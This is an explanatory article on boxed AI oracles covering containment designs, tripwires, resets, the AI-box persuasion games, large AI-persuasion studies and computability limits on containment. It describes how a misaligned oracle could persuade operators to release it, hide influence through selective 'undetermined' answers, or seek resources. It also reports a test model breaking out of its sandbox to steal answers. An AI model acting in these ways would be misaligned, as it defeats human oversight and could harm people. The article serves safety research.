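# Boxed AI oracles: systems that only answer questions, and the risk in answers nobody can explain

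## What a boxed oracle is

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. A boxed oracle runs on an isolated system with no network connection and no machinery to operate, and people reach it only through a controlled channel for questions and answers. The proposal is meant for situations where people have built an AI more capable than themselves and cannot be sure of its goals. They want to use its knowledge, for example about the causes of a disease, without letting it act.

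The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum that hosted much of the early argument. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long scholarly treatment of the idea, and it warned that even a system this narrow presents considerable challenges. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) asks whether anyone could build an oracle and names "Scientist AI", proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, as a current candidate. Scientist AI would form theories to explain data and answer questions from them, without pursuing aims of its own.

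In complexity theory, the word "oracle" has a different meaning. It refers to an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given class of problem, and the question of its motives doesn't arise. A reader of Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, fairly complained that Bostrom's usage invites confusion between the two, but the name has stuck.

### The oracle and the box are separate ideas

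Arbital notes that people often assume an oracle is boxed, and even treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as one subject. But being an oracle restricts what a system does, while being boxed restricts what it is connected to.

A public web chatbot that has no tools and can only reply in text is roughly an oracle without a box. The same is true of the AI in the mathematical model that Mattsson and colleagues study. It takes no action and only advises two opponents, a defender and an attacker. Its advice is public, so the attacker can read anything it says to help the defender. Putting a box around the AI's hardware would not change this.

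A system can also be boxed without being an oracle. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes a test from July 2026 in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking exercise inside an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the open internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. This is rather discouraging evidence about boxes, but weaker evidence about oracles, because a hacking exercise needs a system that can take actions on a computer, and an oracle by definition can only answer questions.

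Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human contact. A box that let nothing out would be safe but useless, so every useful box has at least one opening, and for an oracle that opening is the answer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Boxed AI*, the central difficulty is finding a channel that carries important information but that nothing inside the box could use to manipulate the operators.

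### The machine that the 2012 paper assumes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not tie their analysis to one way of building AI. They did assume that the oracle is a physical machine that occupies a limited space, and that its operators can switch it off and reset it. They also assumed that its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only store, which the operators can attach or detach.

Each assumption makes a precaution possible. Operators can put a box around a machine with a definite edge, but not around a program scattered over the internet. Because they can reset the oracle, they can ask it the same question twice, without it remembering the first time, and compare the answers. A detachable, read-only store lets them choose what the oracle knows when it starts on a question and prevents it from leaving notes there for later runs. Later writers call one run an episode, which lasts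 from the question to the reward and the shutdown or reset that follows.

Today's language models fit this description only partly. They are easy to reset, since a model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh. But their built-in knowledge can't be detached. It sits in the same billions of numerical parameters as their reasoning ability, and nobody can remove what a model knows about human psychology, for example, while keeping what it knows about chemistry. Developers can attach extra documents for the model to read, but this removes none of its built-in knowledge.

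### Genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses the oracle alongside three other types of system, which he calls castes. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, briefly defines them. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool does not behave as though it had goals, much like a spreadsheet adding up a column.

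For example, an oracle asked which road junctions are the most dangerous would name them. A genie told to make one junction safer would get it rebuilt and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to reduce road deaths would keep choosing its own projects for as long as it ran. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that a genie's orders can be fulfilled with a bounded amount of effort, and that the genie may be able to consult its user before and during the work.

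"Tool" does not fit neatly into this series because it describes how a system works inside, while the other names describe what a system is for. An oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world) that can act only through a text channel. Grace sorts the castes by how goal-directed a system is and how much say people continue to have in what it does, and admits that the fit is imperfect. On those scales, an oracle is either a kind of tool or a kind of genie under tight constraints.

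The castes differ less in power than their names suggest. A genie ordered to answer questions is doing an oracle's job, and an oracle can do much of a genie's job if somebody asks it how to do something and follows the instructions. In Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks that each caste can more or less imitate the others and that the real difference is which safety precautions each allows, with an oracle allowing the most. Instead of having a confined genie build something, people might do better to ask an oracle for the blueprint, which they can at least inspect before they build anything. There is a separate dispute about whether a tool of great general ability would remain a tool, which is relevant to how people use the answers.

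### Goals, rewards and misalignment

Much of the argument about oracles depends on whether the system has goals. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it selects its outputs for the outcome they would bring about and adjusts them when circumstances change so that they still lead to that outcome. It doesn't need to have feelings. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with some other goal. Money is a familiar example for humans, and the usual candidates for an AI are information and computing power.

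Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a machine that only answers questions needs goals. He reasoned that correct answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so something in the machine has to steer powerfully towards them, and that a goal of answering questions leads to subgoals such as finding efficient problem-solving strategies, improving its own code and acquiring information. LessWrong's entry extends this argument to an extreme case, in which an oracle might work out that it could answer a hard question more reliably if it converted all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process.

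The argument shows convincingly that something must steer the system toward right answers, and that in a very capable system this steering must be powerful. It is less clear that the steering must extend to the outside world. A chess program searches millions of positions and selects hard for winning moves, but it does not take steps to get a faster computer, because such actions are not among the options it searches. A general question-answerer does include computers and people in its model of the world, so the comparison is not fully reassuring. Grace listed the feasibility of oracles without goals as a topic for further research, and it remains one of the main disagreements in the field.

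A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those that its developers and users intend. An oracle can be misaligned even if it isn't connected to anything. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues propose a small-scale version of this situation. Some chess advisers would be trained to help the player win, and others to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player would be unsure which kind was advising. Both kinds would only suggest moves, and they would differ only in what their suggestions were meant to achieve.

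Misalignment need not involve any malice by the developers, because they mostly train modern systems by reward rather than writing goals into them. A training program runs the system on many tasks, scores the outputs, and adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces whatever produced high scores. If readers score answers by how convincing they find them, training favours convincing answers, which overlap with true answers only as far as the readers can tell the difference. Even with perfect scoring, two systems can behave identically throughout training for different reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

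Bostrom separates two sorts of precaution. Capability control limits what a system can do, and the box is the plainest example. Motivation selection tries to shape what the system aims at. "Only answers questions" can therefore mean that the system has no means of doing anything else, or that it has no inclination to. A system that has the inclination but not the means is an agent that can act only through its answers, and what those answers can achieve depends on who reads them. Developers can use both precautions together, and Bostrom suggests they should.

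Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, sorted the proposals by whether the system has goals. As LessWrong summarises the scheme, a "True Oracular AI" has them. Questions reach it and answers leave it, so it is never causally isolated, and Muehlhauser concluded that it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones. Anyone able to arrange that could build a benevolent AI directly and skip the oracle. The systems without goals come under three names:

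- An Advisor gathers data about the world and works out what people ought to do.
- A Question-Answerer gathers data and computes the answer to a particular question.
- A Predictor takes a body of data and gives a probability distribution over possible future data.

Muehlhauser called these "non-AIs" because he took a true AI to be, by definition, an agent with goals. Few people would now use the word that way, but his division is still useful, particularly between an Advisor, whose answers depend on some standard of what is good, and a Predictor, whose answers do not. The claim that a goal-directed oracle is safe only if its goals are perfectly human seems too strong, because it treats safety as all or nothing. Grace's summary of Bostrom includes the possibility that an oracle with the wrong goals might still be useful, for instance where people can check its answers.

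### What an answer contains

How well people can check an answer depends on what comes with it. A bare answer is only the result, such as a number, a yes, or the structure of a molecule. An answer with a rationale adds reasons that a reader can follow and find more or less persuasive. An answer with a certificate adds something that a mechanical procedure can test, so nobody has to be persuaded. For example, the prime factors of a large number may be very hard to find, but they are easy to check by multiplying them together. A formal proof is also a certificate, because a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step.

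A rationale comes from the same source as the answer, and a system that can give a misleading answer may be equally able to give a misleading reason for it, so a rationale is not even a weak certificate. Certificates avoid this problem, but they exist only for some questions, and not obviously for the most important ones. *Boxed AI* gives the example of an oracle that reports whether a theorem, specified in advance, has a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. It seems conceivable to get that information out of a box safely, but nobody has a plan for using it to avert a catastrophe.

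People can also ask an oracle different kinds of questions. They might want a prediction, such as the price of wheat next June, or a plan or design, such as how to build a cheaper battery. A prediction is about something that will happen anyway, at least if the answer itself does not affect it, and people can eventually check whether it was right. A plan describes something that will exist only if people act on the answer. They then get everything the plan brings about, including side effects they neither asked about nor foresaw. The two kinds can overlap, since a user could get a design by asking an oracle to predict the text of the best battery patent of the next decade.

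### Why accuracy is hard to define

Developers who try to avoid most of these troubles by rewarding an oracle only for accuracy still have to define accuracy in human terms. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of an oracle that is asked for the result of an election and might supply a list of atoms. Every entry could be correct, and the list would be a far more exact physical description than the winner's name, but it would be useless to the person asking, who wants an answer in terms of candidates and votes. These human categories have no simple definition in physics, so the developers have to specify which details matter to people and which do not. That is already a small part of the problem of telling a machine what people value.

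Developers can easily avoid this problem when the question asks for a prediction with a clear outcome and a date. They can fix the form of the answer beforehand, as a yes or no or as a probability for each named candidate, and compare the answer with the official result when it arrives. The human categories are then built into the question, and the oracle cannot choose others. This does not work for an open question such as why a party lost, because many true answers are possible and somebody has to judge which of them is informative. If human raters do the judging, the oracle is again rewarded for whatever satisfies them.

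Designs are even harder to check. "Accurate" hardly applies to a blueprint, and there is no later event, like an official result, to compare it with. The nearest substitute is a list of requirements for the finished object, but a battery can meet every requirement and still do something that nobody thought to rule out.

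## The case for confining an AI to answering questions

If nobody can fully specify what a good answer is, developers can't rely on rewards alone to make an oracle safe. Supporters of confinement instead assume that the system's goals may be wrong and ask how much harm it could still do.

An unrestricted AI can do everything an oracle with the same abilities can do, including answer questions, and a great deal more. Armstrong (2013) called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" for this reason, and added that people can put many extra layers of precaution in place. An oracle's answers can also do harm only if a person reads one and decides to act on it, and that person can wait, ask a colleague or do nothing. An AI that trades shares or runs a laboratory by itself can act without anyone making that decision.

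Confining an AI to answering questions seems to make that AI safer, since taking options away from a system can't give it new ways to do harm. It is less clear that oracles make the world safer. People might build an oracle sooner than they would dare to build an equally capable agent. They might also come to depend on it, which Armstrong lists among the remaining dangers.

### What each restriction blocks

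The simplest restriction is physical isolation. A misaligned AI on an isolated machine can't copy itself to other computers or take over more processors. But isolation doesn't control the content of the AI's answers or protect the equipment inside the room. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that disconnecting a machine from the internet doesn't protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of any tests. An isolated AI might therefore still corrupt the evidence that people use to decide whether to trust it.

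The oracle should also have no manipulators, such as robot arms or factory equipment. Without them it can't build anything or extend its own hardware. But it can still get things built if an engineer works from its drawings.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom prefer simple, inert barriers to clever ones. A thick wall has the drawback that it can't detect anything, but it behaves the same way whatever the AI behind it does. A program that filters the AI's messages has to process material that the AI chose, and an AI more capable than the programmers might produce a message they never planned for.

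Babcock and colleagues therefore also want tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something abnormal. Technical tripwires look for events such as the AI modifying its own code, while semantic tripwires check its reasoning for content such as a plan to deceive its developers. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) argues that semantic tripwires might work because an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them. That decision should be visible, perhaps for only a millisecond, to anyone able to read the AI's reasoning. This assumes that concealment begins with a decision, but training could also produce a system that conceals things out of something more like habit, leaving no such moment to catch. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that kept raising false alarms.

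Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested resetting the oracle after every answer. Each question then goes to a system that has never dealt with its operators, so it can't learn over many conversations which of them is the most credulous. The reset has to be complete, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, includes a secure reset among its six requirements for a container.

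Even a perfect reset erases only what is on the machine. The operators still remember the oracle's earlier answers, and whatever they built from those answers remains. Each new copy also starts with the same goals as the last. If those goals concern the outside world, a copy may give an answer that helps later copies achieve them, even though it will be erased before that happens.

Operators can set a time limit on each question, which restricts how much planning the oracle can do, although an hour on fast hardware may be plenty. Developers can also try to limit how far ahead the oracle's goals reach. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter combine this limit on goals with a sealed room. Their design, called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic AI"), runs on a computer in the room, where a human operator types messages to it and gives it rewards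 between 0 and 1. An episode lasts for a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door before the last step, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step, and the episode finishes before the door opens.

Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps, and that at step 600 BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and do something outside. BoMAI loses any reward from the last 400 steps, and its total is then final, so nothing the operator does outside can raise it. A system that maximizes only its reward in the current episode therefore has no incentive to seek anything from the outside world.

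This is a stronger idea than a plain box because it addresses the motive for a harmful answer as well as the means of escape. It doesn't rule out accidental harm, since the operator still leaves with whatever BoMAI wrote. It also works only if the system's goals are limited to the current episode, which good behaviour in training can't establish. The formal result is that, under a stated assumption, BoMAI is probably unambitious in the long run, which leaves the early episodes uncovered.

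The last restriction is to run the AI inside a virtual world, with as few clues as possible that anything exists outside it. An AI that has never heard of human beings can't easily manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which dealt only with its games, was arguably already in this position. For a superintelligent AI, they would want a proof that even a full description of the virtual world reveals nothing significant about the real one, but they suspect that such a proof may be unattainable.

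It is hard to say how much a very capable system could infer from very little data. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a tiny amount of data might reveal much of how the world works. They also cite the opposing view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation.

It is hard to confine an oracle to a virtual world because people want answers about the real one. An AI asked about a real disease can already infer that there are bodies, medicines and somebody who wants to know. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered nesting virtual worlds, so that an AI that broke out of one would find itself in the next, but did not think the approach very promising. Virtual worlds suit language models especially badly, because these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Such worlds seem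 more useful for watching how an AI behaves before anybody relies on it than for getting answers from it.

### Choosing the question

All of these restrictions leave the answer itself, so *Thinking inside the box* also gives advice to the people asking. They should choose questions with these properties:

- The question is narrow, so that the answer affects only a small part of the world.
- It is specific, so that the oracle has few choices left to make about what the asker wants.
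- People can reverse whatever they do with the answer.
- They can understand the answer, at least well enough to see roughly why it should work.
- They can check it independently, without relying on the oracle's word.

The paper contrasts asking for a better bulldozer with asking how to reorganise the world economy. Engineers know what a bulldozer is for and how its parts work. They can build one from the oracle's design, test it in an empty field, and scrap it if it turns out badly. A plan for the world economy would affect everyone and couldn't be tested separately first. Its faults might take years to appear, and by then reversing it would cause another upheaval. The same oracle, with the same goals, could answer both questions, but a bad answer about the economy could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

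I don't think the rules can be applied only once, when someone writes the question.

Reversibility and clarity depend on the answer, so people have to judge them again when the answer arrives, and again if its use spreads. One prototype bulldozer is easy to withdraw, but a million bulldozers on building sites are not. The rules also exclude much of what people would most want from a superhuman adviser, because the hardest problems tend to be broad and their solutions difficult to test.

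Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set a stricter limit by defining a safe question as one that people could answer without the AI's help, given time. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer that look equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one works, choosing by coin toss would lead to a cure in four and a half years on average, while a correct answer would lead to one in three. A malicious answer would delay the cure to six years, as would an unlucky coin toss.

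The saving is real and the possible loss has an upper limit, but this reasoning covers only one question at a time. Twenty questions in a row, each with two possible answers, let the AI choose among about a million sequences of answers. People could have arrived at any of these by chance, but they were very unlikely to arrive at the one a misaligned AI would prefer.

Similar reasoning favours oracles that know only one technical field. An oracle for structural engineering needs to know about steel and soil, but not psychology or politics. Without that knowledge, it should be worse at persuasion. Attempts at persuasion are also easier to spot, since a mention of the reader's family, for example, would be irrelevant to a bridge design. Its answers also fall in an area where experts have established tests.

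The protection depends on the field, however. An oracle that knows only virology can still give a correct answer that does enormous harm. Developers would also have to build the narrow system on purpose, since they can't strip the other subjects out of a general language model.

### The window between useful and deceptive

Confinement becomes less reliable as an AI becomes more capable, so much of the case for it depends on whether an AI can give useful answers before it can deceive its users from inside the box. If it can, there is a range of ability in which people can use the system with reasonable safety.

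Human abilities are uneven, which is one reason to expect a period when an AI is useful but not yet good at deceiving people. Humans evolved among other humans who lied to them, but they did not evolve to do advanced mathematics. An AI that improved at the same rate in everything might therefore surpass people in mathematics long before it could reliably fool them. Its operators could also erase its memory and ask it the same question again, a handicap no human con artist has faced.

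Turchin compares the window to the safe operating level of a nuclear reactor, where engineers hold a chain reaction steady instead of trying to survive an explosion. He adds that people may need a very capable oracle only a limited number of times. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, then the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

On the same assumption, the chance of getting through 10,000 uses is about 37%. Turchin therefore recommends saving the powerful system for tasks that nothing weaker can do. For example, people could ask it once for the code of a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then run that program as often as they liked.

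The arithmetic works for independent accidents but less well for deception, because a deceptive system could behave perfectly for 999 questions and deceive its users on the thousandth. Nobody knows how to measure the 1 in 10,000 figure either, so the calculation is more useful as an argument for using such a system sparingly than as an estimate of the risk.

Sceptics doubt that the window is wide enough to matter. An AI's abilities may not improve evenly, and some of the most valuable tasks may require the dangerous abilities. An AI that designs a secure computer system has to think like an attacker, and one that works out how to align other AIs has to understand deception very well. The objection is good for those tasks but weaker for a proof in number theory, where the AI could be brilliant without knowing much about people. The window probably exists only for some kinds of question.

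The upper edge is also hard to locate, because a system that has passed it can behave just like one that has not. Operators therefore can't find the edge by waiting for the first obvious deception.

### Containment as an engineering problem

This is partly why Babcock and colleagues treat the box as a place for testing. They agree with critics that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". In their view, the lasting solutions are AIs that learn what people value, and AIs that help people find and fix their faults, or at least do not resist. But developers are unlikely to build either correctly on the first attempt, so they need somewhere to test the failures. In an earlier paper on the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of "leakproofing" an AI, Yampolskiy similarly hoped only that a better protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

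In 2017, Babcock and colleagues found that every major software-isolation product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would contain a system smarter than people. They recommended defence in depth, which means combining several barriers of different kinds, so that a fault in one does not open the others, and adding alarms that catch a partial breach. Turchin's version has four levels and more than 50 measures. He thought they had a relatively high chance of containing an AI of about human ability, but might well fail against a superintelligent one.

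Confining an AI also involves limiting what it knows. Babcock and colleagues would keep psychology textbooks, personal details about the researchers and manuals for the AI's own hardware away from it. They admit that this conflicts with their longer-term plan, because an AI can't learn what people value without learning a lot about people, which would also help it manipulate them.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by cost. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and ordinary isolation software, and mainly protects developers whose AI turns out to be more capable than they expected. Medium containment adds costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude, for example by using specialised hardware or stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold even against a superintelligence, and includes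 measures such as restricting output to a few yes-or-no answers. They expect that developers in a competitive race would not adopt heavy containment, because it would make them fall behind.

The restrictions that would make an oracle safest also make it least useful, and a company under pressure has strong reasons to loosen them. This seems to be the weakest point in the practical case for oracles. The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment suggests that even a leading developer may not contain a model securely enough for what it can do.

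Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used computability theory in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that no general procedure can guarantee containment for every possible program. This doesn't show that any particular box will fail.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles because the general problem of making a powerful AI safe had proved considerably harder than people expected. After reviewing methods for controlling an oracle, they concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

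## The case that answers alone can do the damage

Critics of confinement can grant that the box works perfectly, meaning that nothing leaves the machine except the text of its answers and every reset is complete. People still read the answers and act on them, which is why they built the oracle. If the system has goals of its own, it can use its answers to get readers to take physical actions that it cannot take itself.

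Yudkowsky made the strongest version of this claim in an essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" is probably enough for an AI much smarter than people to escape through them, especially if its developers trained it on terabytes of internet text. He added that developers can't fix this by trial and error, because they would have to run a dangerous system to see whether its outputs deceived or corrupted the operators, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it. He claimed that people are not on course to solve the problem in time, not that it is insoluble in principle.

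Apart from hiding harm inside a design, an oracle could do damage through its answers in three ways. It could persuade an operator to open the box or do something else it wants. It could steer events through a long series of ordinary answers, none of them false or even persuasive. Or it could use its answers to get more hardware and data, simply because these would help it answer better. Nearly all the evidence concerns persuasion.

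### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a game for people who thought a sealed AI was safe because they could always refuse to release it. Two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other playing a gatekeeper who alone can let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI and promised to pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell let him out in the first game, in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let him out in the second, that July, with $20 at stake.

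The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol afterwards. The person playing the AI may not offer anything real, such as money, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count as a win, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

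Yudkowsky later played three more games after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. In total, he was released in three of five games. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin ran another 26 games, with no time limit and with subjects he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them.

Three out of five is very weak evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give way. Even if the players had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and they were not. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine an AI persuading them, though the later players mostly seemed curious. The players may have been more stubborn than a typical operator, or unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion.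 Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

He kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read the winning conversation and decide that it would never have worked on them. This is a reasonable precaution against overconfidence, but it also prevents anyone from judging whether the gatekeepers, who knew there was no dangerous machine at the other end, gave way for reasons that would apply to a real AI. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of the page, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

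The games do count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always refuse. A human using only text changed some such people's minds, and a superintelligent AI would presumably do at least as well. But a careful laboratory would not give one person sole power to release the AI. In the games, the gatekeeper has no real colleagues to consult, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers and left them for others to try.

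### Large studies of AI persuasion

Since 2025 researchers have measured AI persuasion in randomised experiments with thousands of people. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points relative to a control group. A follow-up found that about two-fifths of the effect of an earlier GPT-4o conversation remained after a month.

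Some of their other results bear on the precautions that supporters of confinement recommend. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. Resetting an oracle after one answer would therefore reduce its influence but not eliminate it. Giving a model personal information about the user increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point on average, so hiding the operators' details may protect them less than Babcock and colleagues hoped. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

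A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, none of whom knew whether the partner trying to persuade them was human. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them. Some then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the same AI.

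| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is somewhat encouraging for boxes with a narrow channel, but the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, about as far as some of the world's best debaters did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims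 that were inaccurate.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden aim, and in one condition it also had explicit instructions to manipulate. It changed people's beliefs and behaviour compared with a control group that read slanted information cards. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a monitor that counts suspicious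 phrases might miss the conversations that influence people most.

### From an opinion to an operator's decision

None of these people was guarding anything, and changing someone's view of a tax policy is very different from getting a trained operator to break a rule. Experiments that measure behavior are therefore more informative.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. An AI's effect on opinion therefore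 can't be used to predict its effect on conduct, even for something as easy as signing a petition.

The shift in opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same pattern held in a laboratory, the most worrying operator would be one who already thought the restrictions excessive and needed little prompting to act. Screening for operators who sincerely support confining the AI might then help more than training them to resist arguments.

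The last of the experiments with expert persuaders had a similar result with donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the share they gave by 21 percentage points, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

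These are still small acts that break no rules, whereas an operator who opened a box would risk their career and perhaps much more, and might need a second person's key. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and operators should know a lot about theirs. But these conversations lasted about a quarter of an hour or less, while an operator might talk to an oracle every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. A misaligned oracle would also need only one operator to give way once, and the average effect is a poor guide to how the most susceptible person would respond.

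The studies don't establish how likely a release is, but they make it unreasonable to rely on operators' confidence that they can say no to keep a box safe. They also suggest a simple precaution, which is a mandatory delay before anyone loosens a restriction at an oracle's suggestion. Judging by the follow-ups, a month's delay would reduce the oracle's influence but not eliminate it, and the operators would have to stay away from the oracle during that time.

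### Steering through ordinary answers

An oracle might influence events without persuading anyone of anything unusual. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised the case of an oracle that replies "undetermined" to selected questions. It could influence events through its choice of which questions to leave unanswered, even if every other answer is true and useful. This may be hard to detect, because an honest oracle will also leave some questions unanswered.

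Suppose that a health ministry asks an oracle which of 100 research projects would succeed. An honest oracle would be unable to tell for about 30 of them. A misaligned one replies "undetermined" for five more, because their success would lead to something it does not want, and the ministry spends its money on projects with a definite favourable forecast. Even an auditor who knew the honest rate exactly would have trouble noticing. By chance alone, the number of honest failures in such a batch has a standard deviation of

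√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6,

so 35 failures instead of 30 would not look suspicious.

Resetting the oracle and asking again may not help, since the reset leaves its goals unchanged. Comparing its answers with those of a second oracle that different people trained in a different way seems more promising, although two systems can share a fault. Test questions with known answers would catch a careless system, but not one that withheld information only on questions nobody could check.

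This route requires much more of the system than persuasion does. The oracle must have goals about events long after its answer, and must predict them well enough to change something specific years later by leaving information out of an answer. Ministries may also ignore its advice, and research can go wrong for unrelated reasons. No experiment has tested whether an AI could steer events this way. The argument supports the claim that truthful answers can be harmful more strongly than it supports expecting this particular harm.

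### Asking for resources

In the extreme version of the resource argument, described on LessWrong, an oracle turns the world into computing hardware. In a milder version, a boxed oracle can't seize hardware but can report that a question needs ten times the processors it has. The report may be true, and an operator who wants the answer then has a good reason to supply them. The system can grow this way without anyone having sinister intentions.

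Operators can block the simple version by fixing the hardware budget in advance and refusing every request to change it. That limit is hard to maintain because companies tend to buy more hardware for any useful system, whether or not the system requests it.

The argument also depends on timing. If the oracle is optimizing only its answer to the current question, processors that arrive next month can't improve an answer due today. Asking for them helps only if the oracle is also optimizing its later answers, or can delay this one until they arrive.

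### The computability argument

Operators might try to block all three routes with a program that examines the oracle beforehand and predicts whether running it will harm anyone. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no such program can work in every case rests on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can take any other program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. From there, the argument goes as follows:

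1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and never gets as far as the harmful routine if T runs forever.
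4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its verdict reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and every I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. It defines containment as stopping the machine if its actions would harm people and letting it act otherwise. Perfect containment would need the harm-checker, so it is impossible too. Co-author Iyad Rahwan said in a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that in practice people might not know whether the containment program was still analysing a threat or had already stopped in order to contain it, which would make the program unusable.

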